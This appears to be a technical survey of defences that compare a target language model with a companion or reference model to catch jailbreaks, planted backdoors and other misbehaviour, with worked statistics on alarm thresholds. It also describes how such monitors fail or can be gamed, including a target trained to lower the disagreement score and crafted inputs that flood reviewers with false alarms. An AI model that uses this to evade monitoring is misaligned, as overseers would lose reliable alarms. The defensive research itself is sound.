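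- *Union*, the safety scheme, uses α = 0.8, and the candidates are the ten most likely tokens from each model. A refusal can then get through even if the target hardly considered it. For Vicuna, which is easier to jailbreak, α is 2, so the blend is twice the companion's probability minus the target's.

The choice of scheme depends on the *match ratio*, the share of tokens in a seven-token window that TinyLlama drafted and the blend kept. The threshold starts at 0.6, so the system switches to the safety scheme if fewer than five of the first seven tokens match. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix swaps the two schemes by mistake.) Because the two models' predictions become more alike as a reply goes on, the threshold falls by 0.1 after each window in which the scheme stays the same. From the seventh window, which starts at token 43, the threshold is zero, and only a window with no matches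 would trigger a switch. The system therefore checks the start of a reply closely but would probably miss a reply that turns harmful later.

The researchers tested the defence on 330 harmful requests, each with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer already written. Another language model judged whether each attack had succeeded.

| Target | Attack success without defence | With defence | GSM8K score without defence | With defence | Time per token compared with no defence |
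|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 34.24% | 5.76% | 15.9% | 13.7% | 0.89 |
| Llama2-13b | 32.42% | 5.45% | 32.3% | 26.5% | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7b | 68.79% | 10.30% | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.92 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 49.84% | 5.85% | 81.8% | 75.2% | not reported |

The companion for Llama3.1-8b was a one-billion-parameter Llama. Training Llama2-7b to refuse after harmful openings lowered attack success slightly more than using a companion did, to 4.5%. But the same training reduced Llama3.1-8b's score on grade-school mathematics to 10.3%. Using a companion reduced the score much less, though it still lowered Llama2-13b's by almost a fifth. The companion also made generation faster, because TinyLlama's drafts saved some passes through the larger model. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama2-7b's rate of mistaken refusals rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%.

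### What the match ratio measures

These results measure the defence as a whole, which could work well even if the match ratio were a poor detector of attacks. Attack success also depends on how the system responds to a low ratio and on the 30% weight the companion has before any switch. Neither the paper nor its appendices report a detection rate, a false-positive rate or an AUROC for the match ratio.

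The match ratio also differs from an ordinary acceptance rate because it compares the companion with a blend that includes the companion itself. Suppose the target gives 90% to "Sure" and 10% to "I", the start of "I cannot", while TinyLlama gives them 5% and 95%. TinyLlama drafts "I". Under the normal scheme, the blend gives "Sure" 64.5%, so the draft fails with greedy decoding, which the researchers used. Under the safety scheme, the blend gives "I" 78%, so the same draft passes. The match at that position changes from zero to one even though the total variation distance between the models remains 0.85. A high ratio after a switch may therefore show only that the companion now has most of the weight.

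The companion's weight under the normal scheme matters for the same reason. When the researchers raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, attack success on Llama2-7b rose from 5.5% to 8.2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the higher weight raised the match ratio on some harmful questions, which would have kept the system from switching.

The direct evidence that the ratio responds to harm is a graph of its average for TinyLlama and Llama2-13b. The ratios for grade-school mathematics problems and harmful requests differ clearly, especially in the first few windows. But the two sets also differ in subject and format, and in Sah's server logs the acceptance rate varied by 11 points between kinds of ordinary work. A fairer comparison would use harmless requests on the same subjects, with prefilled openings of the same length.

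A seven-token window is also noisy, which an average doesn't show. If each draft token on ordinary text matched independently with a probability of 0.8, about 15% of harmless replies would have fewer than five matches in the first window. A mistaken switch does little harm in this system because both models will answer a harmless question, which may be why mistaken refusals hardly rose. Such errors would matter much more if every reply with a low ratio went to a human reviewer.

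Wang and colleagues also tested their defence against jailbreaks that do not prefill the answer. These included GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. On Vicuna, the defence reduced the success rate of GCG from 86% to 10% and of PAIR from 80% to 18%. SafeDecoding, an earlier defence whose second model is a fine-tuned copy of the target, reduced them to 0% and 4%. Differences in style can also lower the ratio, and Wang and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for their weaker result, since TinyLlama and Vicuna have quite different conversational styles.

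All of the protection comes from changing the distribution from which the system takes its tokens. Ordinary speculative decoding leaves that distribution unchanged, so the draft model can't make the target more or less safe. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tested this under greedy decoding with Llama and Qwen models on four safety benchmarks, and found no detectable change in the safety of the output, even with draft models chosen to be adversarial. *SafeSpec* (2026), which pairs a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen draft model with a 32-billion-parameter target, also starts from the premise that speculative decoding provides no safety of its own. It adds a separate mechanism that rolls back unsafe text and samples several alternatives to find a safe one.

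### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

People who download a model usually can't inspect the data behind it, so they can't rule out a backdoor. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, compare the suspect model with a *reference model* that has not learned from the same poisoned data. The method, CleanGen, reverses the roles of speculative decoding:

1. The target writes four tokens.
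2. The reference model reads them in one pass and gives its own probability for each.
3. If the target's probability for a token is at least 20 times the reference's, the system discards that token and everything after it.
4. The reference model writes a replacement, and the target continues from there.

Because p can't be more than 1, a ratio of 20 requires the reference to give the token a probability of 5% or less. The token from the earlier example, which had a ratio of 200, would easily be flagged even though the two distributions were almost identical overall.

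Li and colleagues tested five backdoors in models with seven billion parameters. They also tried ordinary speculative decoding with the reference model as the draft model.

| Planted behaviour | Attack success without defence | Speculative decoding | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative remarks about Joe Biden | 35% | 38% | 2% |
| A stray print statement in Python code | 45% | 46% | 0% |
| Mentions of McDonald's | 20% | 8% | 0% |
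| Help with robbery, over two turns | 65% | 85% | 2% |
| Help with robbery, in one turn | 77% | 74% | 3% |

Speculative decoding didn't help, except perhaps against the McDonald's backdoor. It should not change the target's answer probabilities, so the variation in its results presumably comes from chance or differences in software. CleanGen worked against all five backdoors. It took 30% more time per token on average and barely changed scores on a test of general helpfulness. Thresholds from 5 to 50 gave similar results, so the planted tokens probably had ratios well above 50.

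*When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) repeated the test on three other backdoors in Llama 2. Attack success rates, which had ranged from 90% to 99.6%, fell to zero for all three. The paper limits this finding to settings with a trusted reference model suited to the same task and access to token probabilities.

CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on prompts without a trigger. That rate is low enough for a system that repairs text, because a mistaken flag changes only one token. It would be far too high for an alarm that flags whole answers, because almost every long answer would contain at least one flagged token.

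Counting replacements would not solve the problem either, because an alarm based on that number would have rated programs sabotaged by the code-injection backdoor as safer than ordinary answers. That backdoor led to fewer replacements than ordinary prompts did, while the other four backdoors generally led to more. Li and colleagues explain that the planted statement made up only a small part of the program, much as a few bad tokens hardly move the average acceptance rate of a long reply. Replacing the first planted token may also be enough to prevent the rest of the statement. Neither explanation shows why the rate fell below that of ordinary prompts. The triggered prompts all involved Python, however, and the reference may find code easier to predict.

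CleanGen's reference models had 7 or 13 billion parameters and were at least as large as the targets. CleanGen might work much worse with a small companion. Suppose a large target assigns 98% probability to the correct dose of an obscure drug and a small companion assigns it 3%. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 33, so CleanGen would replace the correct dose with the companion's guess. Contrastive decoding uses the same ratio to find a large model's better choices.

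The reference also has to be free of the target's backdoor. A reference with a different backdoor still worked, keeping attack success at or below 5%. But if both models had learned from the same poisoned examples, both would give the planted text high probability and the ratio would be close to 1. A companion distilled from the target runs this risk if any of its training text came from prompts containing the trigger.

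### CleanGen as an alarm, and a detector with one model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, turned CleanGen into a detector. They compared the meaning of the target's original answer with that of the answer after CleanGen's repairs, and flagged the original if the two differed too much. The target was an eight-billion-parameter Llama with backdoors that made it output a command to download and run a malicious script. The table shows averages over five kinds of trigger for this detector and for their own, ConfGuard.

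| Dataset | CleanGen: backdoored answers caught | CleanGen: false-positive rate | ConfGuard: backdoored answers caught | ConfGuard: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about social situations | 94% | 16% | 99% | 2% |
| General chat | 71% | 2% | 99% | 5% |
| Commonsense questions | 80% | 54% | 97% | 8% |

On commonsense questions, CleanGen flagged more than half of the harmless answers. The researchers suspect that differences in size and fine-tuning data gave the target and the reference very different output distributions on this dataset, even without a trigger. Answer format may have contributed, because the target had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with "The answer is" followed by an option, and a reference without that training would probably have written something else. The comparison comes from a team promoting a rival method, and that team also chose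 how to turn CleanGen's repairs into alarms.

ConfGuard needs no second model. It raises an alarm when the target model assigns its top choice a probability above 99% for more than ten tokens in a row. If an attacker plants the same sentence in 10% of 10,000 examples and training runs through the data three times, the model is trained on that sentence 3,000 times and on each ordinary example three times. It therefore generates the planted sentence with almost no uncertainty, whereas ordinary text usually has points where several words could come next. The check added 0.02 seconds to an average response of 5.42 seconds, while CleanGen raised the total to 13.12 seconds.

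The target's own confidence is therefore useful for detecting backdoors, although it is a poor guide to confident errors. A wrong date may be a single confident token among thousands of confident, correct ones, but a run of more than ten confident tokens is rarer. However, ConfGuard's average false-positive rate was 19% with a Qwen target on commonsense questions, and on the same dataset it caught fewer backdoored answers when the attacker had poisoned less of the data. All the tests also used a fixed planted sentence. A backdoor that makes a model speak badly of a politician in different words each time would probably not produce such a run.

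### When the companion gives in too

CleanGen's reference model had not learned from the poisoned data, and TinyLlama had been trained against prefilled openings. An ordinary small model has no such protection against jailbreaks. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) tested how often jailbreaks written for large models also work on small ones. They generated 30,000 attack prompts against three models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and gave them to six models with 125 million to one billion parameters.

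The transfer rate to small models depended heavily on the attack. It was as high as 0.88 for prompts from GCG. For AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts through repeated variation and selection, it peaked at 0.53 and was mostly below 0.2. Attacks also succeeded often on two of the oldest and smallest models, but much less often on two newer ones of similar size.

If a GCG prompt makes both models begin with "Sure", a disagreement monitor has nothing to detect at the start of the reply, and once the harmful reply has begun, the companion can predict the rest more easily. AutoDAN prompts may produce more disagreement, because the small model often gives a safe reply where the large one complies. But Cai and colleagues recorded only whether each reply was unsafe and did not compare the models' probabilities. In one of their examples, a 125-million-parameter model gave an unsafe but barely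 coherent reply. A model that weak might assign low probability to any fluent answer, harmful or not.

One defense instead uses the shared weakness as a warning sign. Before a prompt reaches the target model, a small model writes 20 draft replies, and a version of Llama Guard checks each one together with the prompt. The system blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the drafts are unsafe. Harmless prompts almost never produce an unsafe draft, so even a few unsafe drafts suggest that a prompt is harmful.

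This lowered the share of attacks that got through by an average of 57% for GCG and 8% for AutoDAN, compared with the same guard reading only the prompt. As expected, it helped most with GCG, the attack that transfers best. Accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%. A filter that blocked prompts with high perplexity sometimes caught more attacks but had only 88% accuracy on harmless prompts.

A disagreement monitor needs a small model that resists the jailbreak, but this safeguard works best with one that is vulnerable to it. No single small model would therefore work well for both against the same attack, though an operator could use both with separate models.

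### Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour

A defender can prepare for prefilling attacks and planted backdoors. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) instead studies misbehaviour absent from a monitor's training data. Its benchmark, MOOD, trains monitors on a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations and tests them on seven kinds of failure outside that set: jailbreaks, two kinds of deception about tool use, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery and attempts to control the user.

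The researchers started with a guard model, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma they had trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They then added scores for how unusual a conversation was. One was the perplexity of the conversation under a model fine-tuned to predict safe conversations. Another was the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far the guard's internal activations are from their usual range on safe conversations. The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The averages in the table also include an eighth test set, of familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, on which every monitor's recall was between 90% and 92%. On the seven unfamiliar failures alone, average recall was 31.3% for the guard model and 39.2% for the guard with both scores.

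| Monitor | Average recall on eight unsafe test sets | Recall on jailbreaks | False alarms on safe conversations in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Five guard models, highest score | 37.1% | 48.4% | 0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| Guard, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 70.0% | 97.8% |

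The perplexity score is the closest of these to a disagreement monitor, because it is a form of cross-model perplexity. It raised average recall by about four percentage points and recall on jailbreaks by 15. However, it is computed on the user's messages as well as the reply. Many jailbreak prompts are unusual text, so some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than the target's reply.

The gains were also uneven. Flattering replies contain many words to which a model trained on ordinary conversations assigns low probability, and perplexity raised recall on them from 49.9% to 58.6%. In the tool-use conversations, only a few tokens were unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation hid them. Recall there was 0.1% for both kinds of deception, below the guard's own 0.6% and 2.8%. No monitor in the table caught more than 2% of the insecure code.

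Using several guard models didn't help, because their scores were highly correlated, much like the errors that a target and its companion share.

The last column shows the false alarms that result from treating unfamiliar text as suspicious. The safe Swahili conversations were translations of familiar ones, yet the monitors that used the Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly all of them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute that distance cut false alarms from 98.4% to 7.6% and left recall about the same. An operator can therefore correct this kind of error with little data, but only after discovering it.

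### Why training matters more than size

These experiments suggest that disagreement exposes a fault when the operator knows of a relevant difference in training between the two models. TinyLlama, unlike its targets, had been trained to recover from harmful openings. CleanGen's targets had been trained on poisoned examples, unlike its references. CleanGen's results did not depend on using a smaller reference model, since no reference was smaller than its target.

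SafeDecoding's second model is as large as the target and has extra safety training, but it has not learned to recover from a harmful opening. Under 20-token prefilling attacks on Llama2-7b, the attack success rate with SafeDecoding was 34.55%, no better than without a defence. A TinyLlama companion, with less than a sixth of the parameters, reduced this to 5.76%. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because SafeDecoding intervenes only in the first few tokens of a reply and the two methods blend their models differently.

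CleanGen reports a similar result. Attack success stayed at or below 5% with every reference model, whether it had 7 or 13 billion parameters. The choice of reference did affect answer quality. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter first-generation Llama model with a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 raised the average helpfulness score from 5.58 to 5.96 out of 10. In MOOD, the benefit of adding perplexity had no consistent relation to model size either. As model size increased, the gain in recall fell from 5.1 to 0.2 percentage points for Gemma but rose from 2.8 to 5.4 for Qwen.

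A size difference mostly adds disagreement unrelated to the fault. It probably explains much of Llama2-13b's loss on grade-school mathematics, a subject in which TinyLlama is very weak. Differences in training also add unrelated disagreement, as TinyLlama's mismatch with Vicuna's style and CleanGen's false alarms on commonsense questions suggest. The best companion would therefore be as similar to the target as possible except for the fault. For a suspected backdoor, that could be the same model before the suspect fine-tuning.

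An operator who uses an off-the-shelf small model has no such known difference to rely on. A simple test of the explanation would be to run Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding with TinyLlama before and after its safety training, on harmful and harmless requests about the same subjects. If the safety training is responsible, the match ratio should distinguish harmful from harmless requests only with the trained version. Wang and colleagues report the ratio only for the trained version.

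## How would such a monitor raise alarms in service, and what would break it?

An operator who wants to turn disagreement into alarms needs four steps:

1. The serving software scores every token and averages the scores over short windows, for example of 64 tokens.
2. It compares each average with a baseline from ordinary replies in the same language and on the same kind of task.
3. It adds up the evidence from successive windows and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.
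4. It sends the flagged reply to a slower check, such as a guard model, a stronger model or a person.

No study cited here runs all four steps on a companion's disagreement score. Researchers have tested most of the steps on other signals. The detection rates below are therefore weak evidence of how well a disagreement score would perform, but the methods for setting baselines and thresholds would work for any score.

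### Setting a baseline

*When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) shows the logging is practical. It recorded both models' log-probabilities for drafted tokens in SGLang, an open-source serving program, over 38.9 million rounds of drafting and checking. For each tested token, it logged the acceptance probability, min(1, p/q), and the averages matched the actual acceptance rates to within 0.001.

The study also corrects for difficulty. The software reaches later positions in a draft only after accepting the earlier ones, so the later ones hold mostly easy tokens. The study therefore groups tokens by the target's entropy and gives each group a fixed weight, and a monitor could do the same. Suppose the normal acceptance rate is 95% on low-entropy tokens and 55% on high-entropy ones. Text with 60% low-entropy tokens would average 79%, and a harder passage with only 30% would average 67%. With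 fixed weights of 60% and 40%, both would score 79%, so the harder passage would raise no alarm. The correction should also help detect confident errors, because a rejection stands out more among tokens that are normally accepted 95% of the time.

Position in the reply also matters, so in their work on compressed reasoning models, Ettifouri and colleagues rank each window against healthy windows from the same part of a reply. If 3 of 199 reference windows score at least as high as the new one, its tail probability is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 2%. Ranking requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution and puts scores from different baselines on one scale.

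A baseline for each language and task may still be too coarse. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Speculative Decoding* that the number of accepted tokens in vLLM varies markedly between requests as well as between datasets. According to *Attention Drift* (2026), acceptance also depends on the context length, the operator's standing instructions and the chat template (the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's). An operator who rewrites the standing instructions may therefore need a new baseline.

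### Adding up the evidence

The usual way to combine windows is a *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for inspecting continuous production. The monitor keeps a running total S and updates it with each new score x:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k).

The reference value k lies between the normal average and the average expected during a fault, so S tends to fall on normal text and rise on faulty text. S cannot drop below zero, which keeps a long run of normal text from building up a negative total that would hide a later fault. The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

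Suppose the target normally rejects 20% of drafted tokens and the operator wants to notice a rise to 30%. With k halfway between, at 0.25, and h = 0.20, six windows might look like this:

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of drafted tokens rejected | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Share minus k | −0.03 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Running total S | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

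The alarm goes off at the sixth window. With 64 tested tokens per window, a single-window threshold of three standard errors above normal would be 0.35, so none of these windows would have triggered an alarm alone. The last reset also suggests where the trouble began, here in the third window. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses the last reset to find where the hostile part of a prompt starts.

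Two decoding monitors from 2026 use sums of this kind, but both watch a single model's output, with no companion. In the earlier one, Ettifouri and colleagues scored each token of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for repetition and sudden rises in entropy. They first set the reference value at 0.15, which healthy text often exceeded, and the alarm went off on 93% to 95% of replies. After they raised it to 0.41, the 90th percentile of scores in healthy replies, about 60% of alarms fell on replies that failed, compared with 38% of all replies that failed.

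Their later monitor converts each window's tail probability into a score and adds it to the running total. A typical window, with a tail probability of 50%, lowers the total by 0.58, and a one-in-a-hundred window raises it by 1.69. On the MATH-500 problem set the threshold was 11.43, so an alarm took seven one-in-a-hundred windows in a row, which overlap and together cover 256 tokens. After an alarm, the software deleted the recent text and generated it again with different settings. This raised accuracy from 54.7% to 56.4%, while doing the same at random points did not help. On the harder Omni-MATH set, accuracy did not improve.

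The threshold did not transfer from MATH-500 to Omni-MATH either. Ettifouri and colleagues had to raise it from 11.43 to 47.69 to keep alarms on just under 5% of healthy replies. The higher value corresponds to 29 one-in-a-hundred windows in a row. Both sets contain mathematics problems for the same model, so a threshold for general chat would probably need even more adjustment. The MATH-500 threshold also rested on only 3 alarms among 62 healthy replies, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 1% to 13%.

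A cumulative sum can't make up for a weak per-token score. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured how soon different detectors react when a model starts to write unsupported text. The detectors used text statistics, comparisons with the source document and that model's log-probabilities. A simple detector without accumulation took 30.8 tokens on average to react, and the fastest one, which used a cumulative sum, took 11.5. A better per-token score accounted for 12.9 tokens of the gain and accumulation for 4.5.

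Even the fastest detector caught only 24% of the cases when limited to one false alarm per hundred sound tokens. That limit is far too loose for service. The replies averaged about 120 tokens, so if false alarms were independent, 70% of sound replies would trigger at least one.

### Choosing the threshold

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes the CRC monitor, which sets its threshold by *conformal risk control*. A separate model scores the text after every step, and generation stops the first time a score crosses the threshold. The monitor keeps no running total of the scores.

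To calibrate the threshold for a disagreement score, an operator would collect n replies known to be good and note the highest score in each, since one high score is enough for an alarm. The operator then picks the lowest threshold for which

(false alarms + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable share of good replies flagged. With 999 good replies and a limit of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine. The added 1 allows for the chance that the sample happened to be unusually quiet. It also sets a minimum sample size: a limit of 1% needs at least 99 good replies, and a limit of 0.1% needs at least 999. Because the method counts whole replies, it already allows for the many windows in a long reply, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

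This guarantee holds on average over all the samples an operator might have drawn, so the threshold set from a particular sample can still produce more false alarms than the limit allows. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version that keeps to the limit for all but a chosen share of samples. With that share at 5%, the operator could allow only three false alarms among the same 999 replies instead of nine, so the monitor would miss more bad replies.

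In their experiments, the scores came from models trained to judge text. A seven-billion-parameter verifier that rates steps in mathematical reasoning monitored solutions by Mistral-7B, which solved 26% of the problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90%. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the work, the CRC monitor caught about 80% of Mistral's wrong solutions and 75% of Claude's with the false-alarm limit at 20%. Here a small model usefully monitored a stronger one, but the small model had special training. Because 90% of Claude's solutions were correct, only about 29% of the alarms on them would be right at these rates.

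The quality of the score mattered more than the stopping rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier's scores with Mistral's own token probabilities, the share of wrong solutions caught at a 30% false-alarm limit fell from over 90% to about 50%. They did not test a companion's disagreement as a score. On most datasets, the CRC monitor did about as well as a more elaborate rule that uses the whole history of scores. But on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, the CRC monitor caught 32% and the more elaborate rule 54%, according to the summary, so using the history sometimes helps.

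The guarantee also requires the calibration replies to come from the same distribution as the live ones. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) advises that, whenever the subject matter shifts, operators recheck whether the limit is achievable. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proposes deciding in advance what counts as one alarm, fixing the threshold, and then testing whether it still holds on new data.

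### A million replies

Suppose a service sends a million replies a day, of which one in ten thousand, or 100, are bad. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good replies. If it also catches 70% of the bad ones, it raises 10,069 alarms, of which 0.7% are for bad replies. Reviewers who spend five minutes on each alarm would need about 840 hours to get through one day's alarms.

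A second check by a stronger model makes the workload manageable. If that model clears 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, people receive 563 replies, which take 47 hours to read. These include 63 of the 100 bad replies, so about 11% of what people read is bad. These figures assume that the second model is as accurate on flagged replies as on ordinary ones. It may be less accurate, because a companion tends to flag rare subjects and odd phrasing, which can also be harder for the second model to judge.

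If the 1% false-alarm rate applies to each reply, the service gets 10,000 false alarms a day. If it applies to each 64-token window, a 500-token reply has about eight chances of a false alarm, and the daily total rises to about 77,000.

### Drift without misbehaviour

A small shift in the baseline can multiply false alarms. If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the mean then rises by half a standard deviation, the rate becomes 3.4%, and the service gets 34,000 false alarms a day. If the mean falls by the same amount, there are fewer false alarms, but the monitor also catches a smaller share of bad replies.

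Ordinary maintenance causes such shifts. Fine-tuning the target can cut a companion's acceptance rate by more than half, as the database example from Galgani and colleagues showed. *FastGRPO* (2025) reports a gradual decline during reinforcement learning, with fewer and fewer of a fixed draft model's tokens accepted per round as the target changed. The traffic can also change. *Osprey* (2026) reports that a drafter trained on mathematics averaged 5.06 accepted tokens on mathematics and 1.86 on code.

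Temperature has less predictable effects. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) found almost no change in acceptance between temperatures, probably because the agent had to write in a fixed data format that left few choices at each token. In free text, acceptance typically changes by 10 to 20 percentage points, so an operator has to measure the effect on each service.

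*Quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, also shifts the scores. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's output with the predictions of a trusted copy. When both used the same random seed, about 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. Measuring only the output's surprise under the trusted copy requires no shared seed, but it took five to ten times as many tokens. Running one model in different serving software changed the scores about as much as mild quantization did. A small companion would be a noisier reference than an exact copy, but it would probably detect the same changes over a day's traffic.

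This sensitivity could help detect faults in the serving software. Karvonen and colleagues describe one at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. A companion would give such characters very low probability. A sudden shift in disagreement across all traffic is therefore worth investigating as a possible fault, even if no single reply triggers an alarm.

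Retraining the companion is a more serious problem, because it can remove the signal. *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (Wang, Bie and colleagues, 2026) describes Aurora, a system that trains the draft model continuously on live traffic, counting accepted tokens as positive feedback and rejected ones as negative. Aurora swaps each new version into the server without stopping it, and performance changes in steps after each swap. The draft model can start untrained. Generation with Aurora was 1.25 times as fast as with a well-trained but fixed draft model.

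The same training teaches a companion used as a monitor to copy the target's habits, good or bad. If the target keeps writing that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, each rejected "1941" trains the draft model to propose "1942". After enough repetitions, the two models agree and the warning disappears. *SpecBlock* (2026) updates the draft model when disagreement at rejected positions is large, which is the same evidence a monitor needs. It adds a small penalty for moving away from the original draft model, which might slow the loss of warnings. Neither paper measures whether the draft model picks up the target's mistakes, but the training objective rewards it for doing so.

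The simplest protection is a separate companion that never trains on the target's output. The operator loses the signal that speculative decoding provides without extra computation, but can run the separate model on a sample of replies. *FlexSpec* suggests another way to avoid retraining, in which the draft model shares a set of frozen layers with every version of the target to keep acceptance high after updates. The shared layers would also make the companion less independent.

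Operators can detect drift by rescoring a fixed set of good and bad replies after every change to the companion or the software. Because the replies stay the same, any change in their scores comes from the change in the system. For a new target model, operators need to collect new replies to the same prompts and check them for correctness. Letting the baseline update itself from recent traffic is riskier, because a slow increase in bad replies would then be absorbed into the baseline.

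### When the server keeps more of the draft

Strict speculative decoding leaves the target's output distribution unchanged. Some systems gain speed by keeping drafted tokens that strict checking would reject, as long as the tokens seem close enough to what the target would have written. Bachmann and colleagues found that such a rule could more than triple the number of accepted tokens with little loss of accuracy, but they did not test whether the target became easier to attack.

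Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, tested that for six relaxed rules. Their model pairs included an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 target with a 0.6-billion-parameter draft model, and a similar Llama pair. They measured how much of the target's advantage over the draft model each system kept, where 100% matches the target and 0% matches the draft model. They tested security with jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions an attacker inserts into the material a model processes. They tested usefulness with programming and grade-school mathematics.

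| Pair | Advantage kept on security tests | Advantage kept on usefulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 and 8 billion | 74% | 90% |
| Llama 3, 1 and 8 billion | 72% | 87% |

For the Qwen pair, the published averages imply that the jailbreak success rate rose from 10.5% to about 26%, while accuracy on mathematics fell only from 93% to 90%. Security often began to decline when the system accepted about 30% of drafted tokens, whereas usefulness often held up until about 70%. An engineer who checked only mathematics and programming would therefore see little wrong.

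The results for single rules are less certain because each security test had only 200 prompts. Strict checking should keep 100% of the target's advantage, but the measured figures on jailbreaks were 91% for Llama and 102% for Qwen. One of the relaxed rules kept 99% of it on jailbreaks with the Qwen pair, but made generation only 13% faster there.

Zhang and colleagues trace the difference to the start of the reply, where the relaxed rules change the output most and where a model either refuses or begins to comply. Their remedy checks the early tokens strictly and relaxes the test later. It lowered attack success by up to 92% and kept nearly all of the speed.

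Relaxed acceptance can invert a disagreement monitor's signal, because the looser rule raises the logged acceptance rate, which looks like better agreement, while the system becomes easier to attack. A companion that also served as the draft model would then be scoring some of its own tokens, to which it would naturally assign high probability. To keep the log meaningful, the server has to record the strict acceptance probability, min(1, p/q), whatever rule decides which tokens to keep.

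### Training against the score

A developer who trains the target to lower its disagreement score may not make it more accurate, because the easiest way for the target to lower the score is to become more predictable to the companion. Suppose the companion assigns 60% probability to the wrong year, 1939, and 5% to the correct one, 1941. Writing "1939" adds 0.5 nats of surprise and writing "1941" adds 3.0, so the penalty pushes the target towards the wrong year. If the target trained on cross-model perplexity alone, it would end up writing whatever the companion assigns the highest probability, at the companion's level of accuracy.

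Padding would also lower an average score without correcting the error. A wrong token with a surprise of 5 nats adds 0.1 nats to the average of a 50-token reply, but only 0.025 if the target stretches the reply to 200 tokens with stock phrases.

None of the work cited here trains a target to lower a disagreement score, so how quickly this would happen is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from faults in serving a model. Karvonen and colleagues found that average surprise can look normal while the fault remains, and that detectors relying on it then do little better than chance. Pressure to lower the score could also arise unintentionally, for example if a company chose between versions of a target partly by how fast they run with its draft model. A developer can limit the risk by keeping the score out of training and model selection, and by auditing a sample of replies with a second companion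 not used for either.

Users can also manipulate the score. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mistletoe* that crafted inputs can lower acceptance while the quality of the output looks normal. A low acceptance rate therefore does not prove that a reply is bad, and an attacker could use such inputs to flood reviewers with false alarms.

### Cost and accuracy compared with trained classifiers

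The main alternatives to a disagreement score are guard models and the small classifiers that Zhang and colleagues put on a target's prediction head in *Speculative Probing*. Both are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Each of the small classifiers has about 16,000 to 20,000 trained parameters and leaves the acceptance rate unchanged.

The table gives rough estimates of the arithmetic needed to monitor a 500-token reply from a 27-billion-parameter target, as a share of the arithmetic the target needs to write it. The estimates count arithmetic as parameters times tokens, ignore the prompt, and assume a prediction head with half a billion parameters.

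| Monitor | Extra arithmetic | Labelled examples of bad replies |
|---|---|---|
| Log of acceptance probabilities | almost none | none to compute the score |
| Classifier on the prediction head | under 0.1% | thousands for each task |
| Companion with 4 billion parameters reads the reply | about 15% | none to compute the score |
| Guard model with 8 billion parameters reads the reply | about 30% | none from the operator |

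Reading takes less time than these shares suggest because models often process existing text three to five times as fast as they generate it, according to Karvonen and colleagues. If the target were ten times as large, the companion and guard model shares would be a tenth as big. Zhang and colleagues give formulas for the compute their classifier uses and estimate that each additional task adds less than 1%.

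Their best classifier scored 78.2% on the multilingual safety test where it beat Llama Guard 3. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that answered yes or no, scored 78.1%, and Qwen3Guard, another guard model, scored 74.5%. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on prompts from the same dataset. But a version for a nine-billion-parameter target also scored 79.0% on a different set of prompts, while a more complex classifier that reads the target's internal activations fell from 80.5% to 69.0%.

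The quality of the prediction head matters. The same method scored 64% to 66%, below both guard models, on MiniCPM4.1, whose developers added the head after training the model. MiniCPM4.1 is also a weaker base model, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from the head.

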